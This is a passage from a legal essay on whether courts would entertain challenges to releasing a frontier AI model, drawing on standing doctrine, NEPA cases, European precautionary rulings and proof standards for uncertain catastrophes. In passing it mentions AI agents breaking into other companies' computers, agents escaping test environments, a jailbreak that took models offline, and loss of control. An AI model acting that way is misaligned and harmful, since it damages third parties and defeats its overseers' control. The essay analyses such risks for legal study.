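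| Members | Nearly 500,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Each member's added risk | 1 in 129,000 to 1 in 200,000 of nonfatal skin cancer | About 1 in 34,000 of death | About 1 in 100 of death |
| Expected victims among the members | Two to four | About four | About 1,300 |
| Chance that no member is harmed | About 2% to 14%, if the cases are independent | About 99% | About 99% |

If the judge required a certainly impending injury, as in *Clapper*, the nonprofit would lose, because there is a 99% chance that nothing happens. Under *Mountain States*, it would have a good argument that a small added probability should be enough, because a million deaths are far more drastic than a burnt forest. The government would answer that the nonprofit's members are no closer to the danger than anyone else.

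In the pesticide case, the judges could infer that the rule would give some members cancer, even though nobody could tell which ones. In the Heron case, a judge can't infer that even one member will die, because Heron will most likely harm nobody and has a 1% chance of killing about 380 members at once. This makes the pesticide case a weaker precedent than it first seems, even though the expected number of victims is about the same and each member in the Heron case faces a higher risk of something much worse.

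The nonprofit would probably fail the *Public Citizen* test too. Suppose older models already pose the same risk as Heron, so that Heron doubles it. Each member's total risk over ten years would then be about 1 in 17,000. A judge who reads "substantial" very strictly would probably consider that too low, even though doubling a risk of mass death sounds substantial.

The nonprofit has a stronger case for standing if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Each member would then have about a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it over ten years, compared with the average American's roughly 1 in 900 chance of dying on the road in the same period. A judge who accepted that estimate would find it hard to call the risk trivial. One member would be enough for standing, so the size of the group wouldn't matter.

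Few judges would believe a nonprofit's estimate of how much a new AI model increases the risk of catastrophe. Public Citizen's statistician had records of thousands of real tire failures and still did not persuade the court, and nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. The nonprofit could also easily repeat his mistake about the warning lights. A new model may reduce some risks, for instance by helping engineers fix software before criminals attack it, so the nonprofit would have to estimate the net effect. In *Food & Water Watch v. Vilsack* (2015), a case about poultry inspections, the D.C. Circuit accepted that plaintiffs don't always need an exact number, but it dismissed the case.

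### Groups that have already spent money

A nonprofit can try to avoid these calculations by pointing to a loss it has already suffered. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a fair-housing group in Virginia sued a landlord who allegedly steered Black and white tenants to different buildings. The US Supreme Court let the group sue because the landlord's practices hampered its counselling of home-seekers and drained its resources. For the next four decades, many lower courts let groups sue largely because they had diverted staff and money to fight a defendant's conduct.

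In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court mostly ended organizations' ability to sue because they had spent resources opposing a policy. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules for the drug mifepristone. The associations had paid for their own studies, petitioned the agency and campaigned publicly. But Justice Kavanaugh's unanimous opinion said a group "cannot spend its way into standing", as quoted in Duane Morris' *Supreme Court Puts an End to "Resource Drain" Standing*. The law firm Severson & Werson explains that *Havens* was different because the landlord had given false information to the housing group's own Black employees.

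The doctors lost too. The Court considered them "concerned bystanders", according to the National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update*, and rejected the argument that they must have standing because otherwise nobody could sue. Most people who want a federal agency to be stricter about AI are in much the same position.

California's rule is easier to meet. A group suing under the Unfair Competition Law can't use its members' losses to meet the lost-money requirement that voters added in 2004, but it can use its own spending. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy of discouraging referrals outside its network. The association's lawyer estimated that staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for doctors and asking two state departments to step in.

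The California Supreme Court held that this kind of spending can count as lost money, because salaried staff would otherwise have done other valuable work. The group must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, and the defendant's practice must threaten that mission. The costs must be separate from the costs of suing, but the amount hardly matters. Ryan Mellino of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog points out that the court also rejected Aetna's attempt to limit such suits to plaintiffs with "business dealings" with the defendant. A nonprofit can therefore sue an AI company without having bought anything from it.

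California's rule gives a large advantage to people who fear a catastrophe. A federal judge has to consider how likely the catastrophe is before she can hear the case. In California, a nonprofit can sue by showing, for example, that three employees spent the spring on AI safety instead of car safety. The California Supreme Court explained that the state's voters also left out of the statute the federal requirement that a ruling be likely to redress the harm. A developer could still argue that stopping one company achieves little, but only to oppose an injunction, not to challenge the nonprofit's right to sue.

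The developers have two reasonable replies. One is that *Aetna* relied on the broad reading of *Havens* that the US Supreme Court rejected a year later. California's voters took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, so perhaps the state's rule should narrow too. But *Aetna* interprets a state statute, and the voters presumably meant the federal rule as it stood in 2004. In any case, a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna* until the California Supreme Court changes the rule.

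The other reply is that the loss must be "a result of" the practice. Aetna's policy was already in force when the doctors' association responded to it. A group that spends money responding to an unreleased model is reacting to a plan that the developer may never carry out. The group would have a stronger argument if it pointed to something that has already happened, such as agents breaking into other companies' computers.

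Moving such a case from state to federal court also helps a developer less than it might expect, because a federal judge who finds that the plaintiff lacks federal standing generally has to send the case back instead of dismissing it.

### Who has the best chance

People who want a model released have the least trouble getting into court. A developer whose model the government blocks can point to its lost sales as the harm. Before he joined the Supreme Court, Scalia argued that citizens who want stricter regulation should find it hard to sue. Warshaw (2013) describes how Scalia appeared to write this view into law in *Lujan* and an earlier case.

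Competitors can often show lost sales too. In 1970 the Supreme Court let data-processing companies challenge a federal decision that allowed banks to sell the same services. If a regulator unlawfully waived a safety test for Heron, a rival that had paid for the test could make a similar claim. The rival would also have to show that the law was meant to protect its interest, and a judge might decide that a safety law is meant to protect the public's lives, not a rival's profits. Lost sales would count as an injury under California's Unfair Competition Law. But a rival may want delay more than safety, and it has little reason to argue for a rule that would stop its own next model.

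Residents are in the weakest position. Under *Lujan*, someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can complain that officials skipped a required environmental study, even if the dam won't be finished for years. Congress could give residents a similar right to a study or a hearing on a new model, but they would still need a stake of their own, and a model has no site for them to live near. In California, a private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must show a special injury. *Aetna* covers only organizations, and some federal judges have ruled that an individual's unpaid time isn't a loss under the Unfair Competition Law, so the woman in Oakland probably can't rely on the evenings she has spent reading system cards.

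Even someone already harmed by an AI agent may struggle to get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a driver unconscious during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but refused to consider banning the chokehold, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again.

California's courts make it easier for residents to sue officials, because they can let a citizen enforce a clear public duty without having a personal stake. If the state required its officials to review a model before release and they skipped the review, a resident could probably ask a judge to order it. Residents can't use this rule against a developer.

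A researcher can't sue just because she understands the danger well, since expertise doesn't count as an injury. She has a stronger claim if a law entitles her to information and someone withholds it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for records about a lobbying group because they wanted to use the information when voting. Her employer may have a better case than she does. A nonprofit institute that took staff off other projects to investigate a dangerous model could try to rely on *Aetna*. Otherwise, a researcher is probably most useful as an expert witness for another plaintiff.

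A nonprofit suing in federal court can rely on its members' injuries but usually not on its own spending, while California's Unfair Competition Law lets it rely on its spending but not on its members' injuries. Complaining to an agency first doesn't solve the problem of standing in federal court. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, a Wisconsin group filed a complaint with the state's elections commission, which declined to review it. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that neither the group nor its members had standing to demand a response.

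State attorneys general have the best chance of being allowed to sue. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court gave states "special solicitude" when it let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. That advantage has since weakened in federal court. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests.

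Attorneys general mostly don't need special treatment in their own states' courts. California's attorney general, its district attorneys and the city attorneys of its largest cities can all sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that anyone has lost money. The woman in Oakland can't make any of them sue, but if the attorney general turns her down, she can take her evidence to the district attorney of Alameda County, who doesn't need his permission to sue.

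## How courts have treated feared catastrophes from other technologies

A plaintiff with standing still has to persuade the judge that the law forbids the release. Judges have rarely decided this about AI, but for half a century people have asked them to stop other technologies that might cause an unprecedented disaster, including genetically modified bacteria, nuclear waste storage sites and a particle collider. The challengers who won usually did so by showing that officials had failed to examine the risk, and rarely by proving that the risk was high.

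Most of the American cases involve the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, which became law in 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the effects of any major action that may significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a reactor. An agency can begin with a short environmental assessment, but if that points to a significant effect, it has to write a full environmental impact statement. Courts only check whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences first, so NEPA doesn't stop an agency from approving something dangerous.

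### Bacteria that protect crops from frost

In 1982 two scientists at Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, wanted to spray gene-altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans in northern California. Some natural bacteria help ice form on leaves. The scientists had altered theirs not to do this, and hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones. The university needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because it received NIH money for gene research.

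This would have been the first NIH-approved release of gene-altered organisms to go ahead. Opponents led by the Foundation on Economic Trends, which campaigned against genetic engineering, feared that the bacteria would spread beyond the field and irreversibly disrupt nature. A congressional subcommittee called such releases a "low probability, high consequence risk".

Neither side had data from earlier releases. The opponents' best document was a 1976 NIH warning that an escaped organism might multiply and that ending the experiments would not stop it. The scientists could point out that bacteria without the frost-forming trait already occurred in nature. NIH's expert committee first backed the experiment by only 7 votes to 5, then by 19 to 0 after the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one. The committee's minutes contained a single sentence on the danger of spreading, taken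 almost word for word from the scientists' application. It was that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away, but few would survive.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order stopping the experiment because NIH had admitted that some bacteria might escape but had never considered what would happen if they did. The court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. NIH also could not avoid a fuller study by calling the effects unknown, because federal regulations at the time listed "unique or unknown risks" as a reason for one. But the court lifted a ban on NIH approving any other release because it considered that ban too broad.

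Challengers did worse when officials had already studied the risks. In *Mack v. Califano* (1978), a man who feared that mutant bacteria would escape from a laboratory asked a federal judge to stop a gene experiment. The government had already completed an environmental impact statement, and the judge refused. After the Berkeley case, the Environmental Protection Agency permitted a field test of altered bacteria under its pesticide rules. The Foundation sued again and lost in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). In 1987, a company and the Berkeley scientists each sprayed their bacteria on fields in California, about three years later than the scientists had planned. No harm is known to have followed.

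An official who cleared an AI model by copying the developer's account of its safeguards would be vulnerable to the argument that defeated NIH. The Berkeley case also shows how a challenge to an approval can stop a private party. NEPA binds only federal agencies, but the university couldn't lawfully go ahead without a valid approval, so the court could stop it too. This argument would probably fail against OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which does not seem to have needed an approval.

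### Why judges defer to scientific predictions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its predictions more carefully than NIH had. In the 1970s it adopted a standard table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of a reactor's fuel, for use in every licensing decision. In preparing the table, the Commission assumed that the waste would release nothing harmful once sealed underground. The Natural Resources Defense Council and others feared that it would leak at some point during the thousands of years it stays dangerous.

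The commission had evidence from geologists that suitable salt beds could hold the waste, but nobody had built such a storage site, and the commission acknowledged the uncertainty. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule, mainly because the zero-release assumption kept that uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". The commission had disclosed what it didn't know and explained why it thought the uncertainty wouldn't change any licensing decision. It had also overestimated other releases in the table, which left some margin for error. The United States still has no permanent storage site for spent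 reactor fuel, so nobody has been able to check the prediction.

If the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested a model and explained in writing why the remaining risk was acceptable, a challenger with an equally good expert would probably lose. Courts would defer just as much to officials who blocked a model, so a developer would also find it hard to win by disputing the science.

But judges defer to the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision, and the D.C. Circuit refused to supply reasons that NIH hadn't given. The administration has published no reasons for clearing GPT-5.6, so a judge would have very little to defer to, if a court could review the decision at all.

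### Terrorists and nuclear fuel

In December 2001 the utility PG&E applied to store spent nuclear fuel in up to 140 steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. A local group called the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and its allies argued that the casks would be a target for terrorists and would make an attack on the whole plant more likely, but they had no estimate of how likely an attack was.

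The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorism in its environmental review. It said an attack was too far removed from its decision to grant a licence, and that a study would be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk. It also argued that NEPA didn't require a worst-case analysis and that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four reasons in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The court said an agency can study how attackers might get in, what weapons they might use and how much radiation might escape without knowing how likely an attack is. The commission already did this in its security planning, and since 1977 it had required plants to prepare for a hypothetical attack by a specified number of people with specified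 training and weapons. The judges couldn't see how the commission could treat terrorism as a serious threat in security planning but as speculation in an environmental review.

This reasoning carries over to AI better than almost anything else in the American cases. Officials run classified tests of how well models can hack, and in June 2026 they forced two models offline over a jailbreak, so they would find it awkward to tell a judge that misuse is too speculative to study. The lack of a reliable probability would not excuse them from studying it either, because a laboratory can test whether a model gives useful help with a virus without knowing how many terrorists will seek that help.

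However, the Ninth Circuit doesn't accept every chain of events. In 1988 it rejected a claim that a military radio network would make nuclear war more likely, and in the Diablo Canyon case it still considered that fear "remote and highly speculative". A judge would probably treat help with a bioweapon more like the risk in Diablo Canyon than the risk from the radio network, since developers themselves test for it. Loss of control is harder to classify because, although companies plan for it too, a challenger would need to explain how a particular model could go from misbehaving in a test to doing lasting damage.

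The Mothers for Peace won only a supplementary assessment, in which the commission again found no significant impact. The group challenged the assessment and asked for a closed hearing in which it could see the secret security information. It lost on both points in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), and PG&E stores fuel in the casks today. When opponents of a Navy redevelopment in downtown San Diego also raised the risk of terrorism, the Ninth Circuit held in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016) that the Navy had to consider an attack but had already done so adequately.

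Like the Mothers for Peace, someone worried about an AI model's hacking abilities could have a right to make officials study the danger but not to read the findings.

Another appeals court disagreed with the Ninth Circuit about terrorism. New Jersey opposed a 20-year licence renewal for its Oyster Creek reactor because the commission hadn't studied an attack from the air in its environmental review. In 2009 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, upheld the commission. It held that renewing a licence did not have a close enough causal link to the damage a terrorist might do, because the attacker would make his own decision and the commission doesn't control the airspace. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the two courts disagreed. The commission has since considered terrorism in its environmental reviews only for sites in the Ninth Circuit's territory.

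The courts disagreed less about the facts. According to FindLaw's summary of the Oyster Creek decision, the commission had also addressed the effects of an attack in its earlier impact statements. It had concluded that the effects would be no worse than those of a severe accident, and New Jersey hadn't shown otherwise. The Ninth Circuit might well have accepted that analysis as a hard look.

For someone who fears that terrorists will misuse a model, the Third Circuit's view of causation would be a second obstacle after standing.

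### A black hole near Geneva

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to start the machine in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border. The two men feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

The plaintiffs relied on published theories that the collider might make microscopic black holes, and on the absence of direct proof that these would be harmless. According to *Suit to Halt Big Collider in Europe* (2008), a panel of physicists appointed by CERN concluded that the collider would produce nothing that cosmic rays hadn't already produced in billions of years of collisions. Because the Earth has survived those collisions, CERN could cite a very long record of similar events, whereas AI developers have no such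 natural experiment.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) without deciding who was right about the physics. According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009), she reasoned that there was no major federal action to study because the United States had contributed about $531 million, less than 10% of the project's cost, and didn't control it. The collider had already run for nine days and broken down by the time she ruled.

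The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in a short decision, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The judges found that Wagner had not shown a credible threat of harm. They added that even if the collider did destroy the Earth, the US government's failure to write an impact statement would not be the cause.

In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a German woman who wanted her government to use its vote as a CERN member against experiments she feared would cause a disaster. The court held that she had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause the damage, no matter how large the feared disaster was. People who fear AI have a similar task, but they can support their explanation with experiments on actual models.

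In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considered what a judge should have done if the case had got as far as the physics. Almost everyone who could follow the argument belonged to a profession that wanted the collider to run, and most of the panel's members worked at CERN. The critics were more independent but mostly knew less. A judge can't settle such a dispute by counting experts, and she can't check the equations herself.

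Johnson proposes that the judge examine the people and their methods instead. She can ask whether the theory behind their assurances is still changing, whether their earlier safety work contained mistakes, whether they were too ready to believe good news, and whether money, careers or loyalty might have influenced them. Physicists had first said that colliders lacked the energy to make black holes. When new theories suggested that the Large Hadron Collider might make them, CERN replied in 2003 that they would evaporate at once, though nobody had ever observed such evaporation. The 2008 panel added the evidence from cosmic rays and very dense stars. A judge could fairly ask why the earlier assurances had sounded so confident, although the changes don't prove that CERN was wrong, since scientists are supposed to improve their arguments.

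The method would suit AI well. A judge may be unable to follow a paper on how a model represents its goals, but she can find out who paid the outside testers and whether the developer correctly predicted what its last three models would do. The conflict of interest differs from the one at CERN, where experts with a stake in the collider agreed that it was safe. Several people who run AI companies have warned that the technology could be catastrophic. People seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own products, which makes these warnings more credible, though some critics think the warnings help to advertise how powerful the models are.

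### The precautionary principle in Europe

European law addresses uncertain risks more directly. Its precautionary principle allows public authorities to act against a risk to health or the environment before scientists have proved the risk is real.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers were giving livestock an antibiotic called virginiamycin to make them grow faster. In 1998 the EU's governments, acting through the Council, banned it as a feed additive. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making a related group of human medicines ineffective. Denmark had supplied early evidence, including an experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria inside rats. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed this evidence and found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer,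 the only producer, sued to overturn the ban.

The EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the court as saying that officials don't need "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real, but can't act on "a purely hypothetical approach" based on conjecture. Before acting, they must have scientists assess how likely and serious the harm is. The court also allowed the Council to depart from its committee's conclusion, provided the Council's own reasons were of a comparable scientific standard.

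Regulators would clearly be permitted to restrict an AI model that had coached testers through part of a bioweapon protocol, and probably one whose agents had broken out of a test environment. A general argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will turn on people looks more like the conjecture the court had in mind, unless someone connects it to observed behaviour. If the European Commission restricted a model after a proper evaluation, the developer would have trouble overturning the decision on the ground of expert disagreement alone.

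*Pfizer* is less useful to outsiders who want to force the Commission to act, because the court decided only that officials *may* ban something on uncertain evidence, not that they must.

Sweden came closer to establishing a duty in *Sweden v Commission* (2007). The Commission had approved paraquat, a weedkiller that Sweden had banned at home. Sweden pointed to studies linking paraquat to Parkinson's disease, which the officials' file didn't assess. The court annulled the approval, partly for this reason, and paraquat has stayed off the EU market. A national government doesn't have to show that a decision concerns it individually, so Sweden avoided the test that most NGOs fail. A government worried about an AI model could also sue the Commission without meeting that test, but it would have no approval to challenge.

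In *Blaise* (2019), French activists who had damaged containers of the weedkiller Roundup in shops argued in their defence that the EU's pesticide approval system breached the precautionary principle by relying on manufacturers' own studies. The Court of Justice upheld the system, in a ruling that *Fact or Fiction* examines in detail. The Court reasoned that manufacturers have to prove their products safe and can reasonably supply the tests, but that officials must also weigh independent evidence and must not automatically prefer the manufacturer's. The Commission's supervision of frontier AI models also depends heavily on developers' own tests, and a similar duty to weigh independent evidence would be valuable to outside researchers.

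### What NGOs must show to reopen an approval

The EU's environmental review procedure lets NGOs object to some approvals without meeting the *Plaumann* test. The German group Testbiotech used it against genetically modified soybeans that the Commission had allowed onto the market.

One of these was a Monsanto soybean that produces its own insecticide and tolerates a weedkiller. Testbiotech and two other groups feared it could harm people's health, including by causing immune reactions. They had no studies showing such harm, but argued that the European Food Safety Authority had relied on inadequate tests and had not properly examined how the plant's toxins might act in combination with other substances. The Commission refused to reopen the approval, and the General Court dismissed the groups' claim for lack of evidence. The groups complained on appeal that the court had set an "impossible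 burden of proof", according to ClientEarth's *EU internal review mechanism*.

In *TestBioTech and Others v Commission* (2019), the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal but clarified the standard. An NGO must present facts or legal arguments substantial enough to raise serious doubts about the Commission's assessment, but it doesn't have to prove that the product is unsafe. *Internal review procedure*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, describes another case in which the General Court accepted the "serious doubts" standard but at some points still expected the NGO to provide definitive proof.

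Testbiotech had more success challenging the approvals of three other soybeans, whose nutritional content had been altered. The Commission had refused to consider most of the group's arguments because it thought health risks from food fell outside environmental law. The General Court (2018) annulled that refusal, noting that a modified plant has to be grown before it can be eaten and is part of the natural environment while it grows. The Commission had to reconsider the group's request, but the approvals stayed in force.

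*GMO authorisations and the Aarhus Regulation*, a study of these cases, calls for different rules of evidence so that judges would review the Commission's scientific choices thoroughly. One good reason for this change is that the company usually holds the data an NGO would need to raise a serious doubt. AI researchers are in a slightly better position because they can test a hosted model with an ordinary account and give the Commission a jailbreak that its staff can quickly reproduce. But they can do this only after the release, and the Commission has no approval of the model to reopen.

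### Whether the pattern survives Seven County

These cases are well known but not a representative sample, so we can't estimate a success rate from them. They do suggest why outsiders win more often by showing that an agency failed to examine a risk than by proving the risk itself. A judge with no scientific training can see from an agency's file that nobody asked where the bacteria would go, but not whether the bacteria would have done any harm. The villagers of Wilsonville are an exception because they got a toxic waste site closed by proving it was dangerous, but their experts were describing ordinary chemistry and sinking ground.

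If officials failed to examine a risk, they can often correct the failure by examining it, and the project then goes ahead. The delay would matter more for AI than it did for nuclear waste. Congress now gives agencies one year to complete a short NEPA assessment and two years to complete a full statement, and newer models will have overtaken a frontier model that has to wait that long. A developer would therefore fight a purely procedural challenge very hard.

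The Supreme Court made such challenges more difficult in 2025. A group of Utah counties had won approval from the federal Surface Transportation Board for an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the approval because they feared pollution from extra drilling in the basin and extra refining at the destination. The board's impact statement of more than 3,600 pages mentioned these effects without analysing them fully, which the D.C. Circuit found inadequate. Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that the justices reversed that decision 8–0 because the drilling and refining were separate projects and the lower court had not deferred enough to the board.

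Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA Environmental* explains that judges must now accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a study if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Challengers will usually lose if they argue only that officials should have run more tests, but they still have a case if officials ran none, because an agency must act reasonably and explain itself. The one sentence NIH borrowed about escaping bacteria would probably still be inadequate today, though NIH would have an easier time in court than in 1985. The White House council that wrote the regulation on "unknown risks" rescinded its NEPA rules in 2025.

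The government could also cite the passage on separate projects to argue that a terrorist's attack is even further from the approval of a model than an oil well is from the approval of a railway. The challenger could answer that other officials regulate oil wells, whereas the agency approving a model could require safeguards against misuse. She could add that the scope of a statute is a question of law, on which judges have owed agencies no deference since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Her answer seems better, but the Third Circuit's view of terrorism suggests that some judges would side with the government.

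*Seven County* may hurt challengers most after they win. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court doesn't always have to set an approval aside while the agency corrects its study. A railway takes years to build, so a corrected study can still arrive in time. If a judge left an approval to release open weights in place for even a day, the corrected study would come too late.

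For now, NEPA offers almost no way to challenge the release of a model, because no agency has to approve one. People normally sue under NEPA through the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress has largely exempted export controls. A challenger might try to use a related approval, for instance if the Energy Department let a developer build a data centre on federal land. The department would normally have to study the centre's use of water and electricity. But a challenger who wanted it to study the models trained there would be making much the same argument that the environmental groups lost in *Seven County*.

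The nearest equivalent to NIH's mistake may be an AI developer skipping a test that it committed to in its own safety framework, in violation of California's SB 53. A judge could see that omission as easily as the D.C. Circuit saw the one in NIH's minutes.

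## How much proof an uncertain catastrophe should require

A challenger who can't point to a skipped test has to argue about the danger itself. Suppose she claims that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The judge has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is high enough to justify stopping a release, and how sure he must be that the figure is right. He also has to know which side loses if he can't decide from the evidence. And he should ask what order she wants, because an order to publish a test report would burden the developer much less than an order never to release Heron.

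How probable the harm is and how sure the judge must be are separate questions, though people often confuse them. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that her facts are more likely true than not. If the law forbade any release with a risk above 1 in 1,000, she would have to show that Heron's risk was probably above 1 in 1,000, but not that the catastrophe itself was more likely than not.

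A judge can also be nearly certain how big a small risk is, yet very unsure about the size of a larger one. If a revolver has one bullet in its six chambers and someone spins the cylinder, the judge knows the chance that it will fire is 1 in 6. The nonprofits in San Francisco call the AI executives' own odds of disaster "intolerably high" in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of 25%, which is higher than the revolver's, but nobody knows how to check it. They also quote Sam Altman, who gave no number when he said in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

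### Asbestos in Lake Superior

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed the waste into Lake Superior, eventually about 67,000 tons a day. Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. In 1973 the US government and its allies began to argue that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos. Workers who breathe a lot of asbestos get cancer more often, but nobody knew whether the amounts in Silver Bay's air or Duluth's water were dangerous. After 139 days of trial and more than 100 witnesses, a federal judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once. The order in effect closed the plant, which employed about 3,000 people.

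In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA*, Judge Myron Bright (1975) wrote for the federal appeals court that fibres from the company's plant were not more likely than not to cause harm, and that nobody could predict a rise in cancer. But he thought the fibres gave rise to "a reasonable medical concern for the public health", and the court upheld an injunction on that basis. It gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land or shut down, but required it to start reducing its dust sooner because the air seemed more dangerous than the water.

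This case is one of the best precedents for someone who fears an uncertain catastrophe, but it depended on legislation, and nobody has passed comparable legislation for AI models. A federal statute allowed action against pollution that broke state water standards and was "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The company was also violating Minnesota's air rules. The court chose not to rely on federal nuisance law.

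A year later, the same court showed how much the wording matters. The company's permit prohibited "material adverse effects" on the water, and the trial judge had fined the company, reasoning that a reasonable medical concern amounted to such effects. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), the appeals court disagreed and upheld the fines only because the waste had discoloured the lake.

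Reserve kept dumping waste in the lake until 1980. In AI, five years would cover several generations of models.

### Lead and benzene

In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from cars. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate fuel additives that "will endanger the public health". Manufacturers argued that this wording required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm.

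In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by 5 votes to 4. The majority reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can be enough. It described the risk needed as "inversely proportional" to the harm. Taken literally, this means that if a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths justifies action, so does a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths.

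Justice Ryan proposed much the same rule five years later in the Wilsonville waste case. But he meant it for judges deciding nuisance cases, while the D.C. Circuit was interpreting an agency's powers. The court reasoned that deciding which risks are significant is partly a policy judgment, which Congress had given to the agency. *Ethyl* would therefore help a regulator defend a restriction on a model much more than it would help a nonprofit asking a judge to impose one.

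In 1980, in a dispute usually called the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene can cause leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which issued the rule, had assumed that no amount of such a substance was safe. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" doesn't mean "risk-free", and that the agency had to find a significant risk before lowering the limit.

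He said that a 1 in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a glass of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapour might well be. The agency had to show that the risk was more likely than not significant, but it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

Stevens's figure was each exposed person's chance of dying, whereas Heron's 1 in 1,000 is the chance of an attack. An attack that killed a million Americans would kill about 1 in 340 of them, so each American's chance of dying because of Heron would be about 1 in 340,000. Stevens didn't have to decide which figure matters when a single event would cause all the deaths.

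### Orders before a trial

A challenger usually can't wait for a trial, so she asks for a preliminary injunction. In federal court she must meet the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmentalists wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales. Lower courts had granted an injunction partly because they saw a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court found that standard too lenient and required irreparable harm to be *likely* without an injunction. The challenger must also be likely to win at trial, and the balance of hardships and the public interest must favor her.

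This standard is very hard to meet for anyone who fears an unprecedented disaster. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in dissent that courts had traditionally used a sliding scale, sometimes accepting a lower likelihood of harm when the claimant had a very strong case. Most federal judges now require claimants to show first that harm is likely, however strong the rest of their case is.

A challenger could try to redefine the harm as the added risk that arises when officials commit themselves before they understand the consequences. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, recognized this harm in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a case about a cargo port on an island in Maine. Such harm is likely, even certain, whenever officials skip a required study. But Breyer was applying the National Environmental Policy Act, which offers almost no way to challenge the release of a model.

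State courts are more flexible. Before trial, California's judges weigh the claimant's chance of winning and the harm to each side, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Florida's attorney general argues for an even easier test. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he says that a state enforcing a statute that provides for injunctions has to prove only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm. If he is right, Florida could win an order by showing that OpenAI probably deceived consumers, without showing that a disaster was likely. But an order about training new models would be harder to justify if the link between the deception and the disaster were weak.

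Developers face a similar burden when they ask for a preliminary order. In March 2026, a judge refused X.AI's request to suspend a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A nonprofit that offered only a general theory of how AI might escape control could expect the same refusal.

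### Weighing the two possible mistakes

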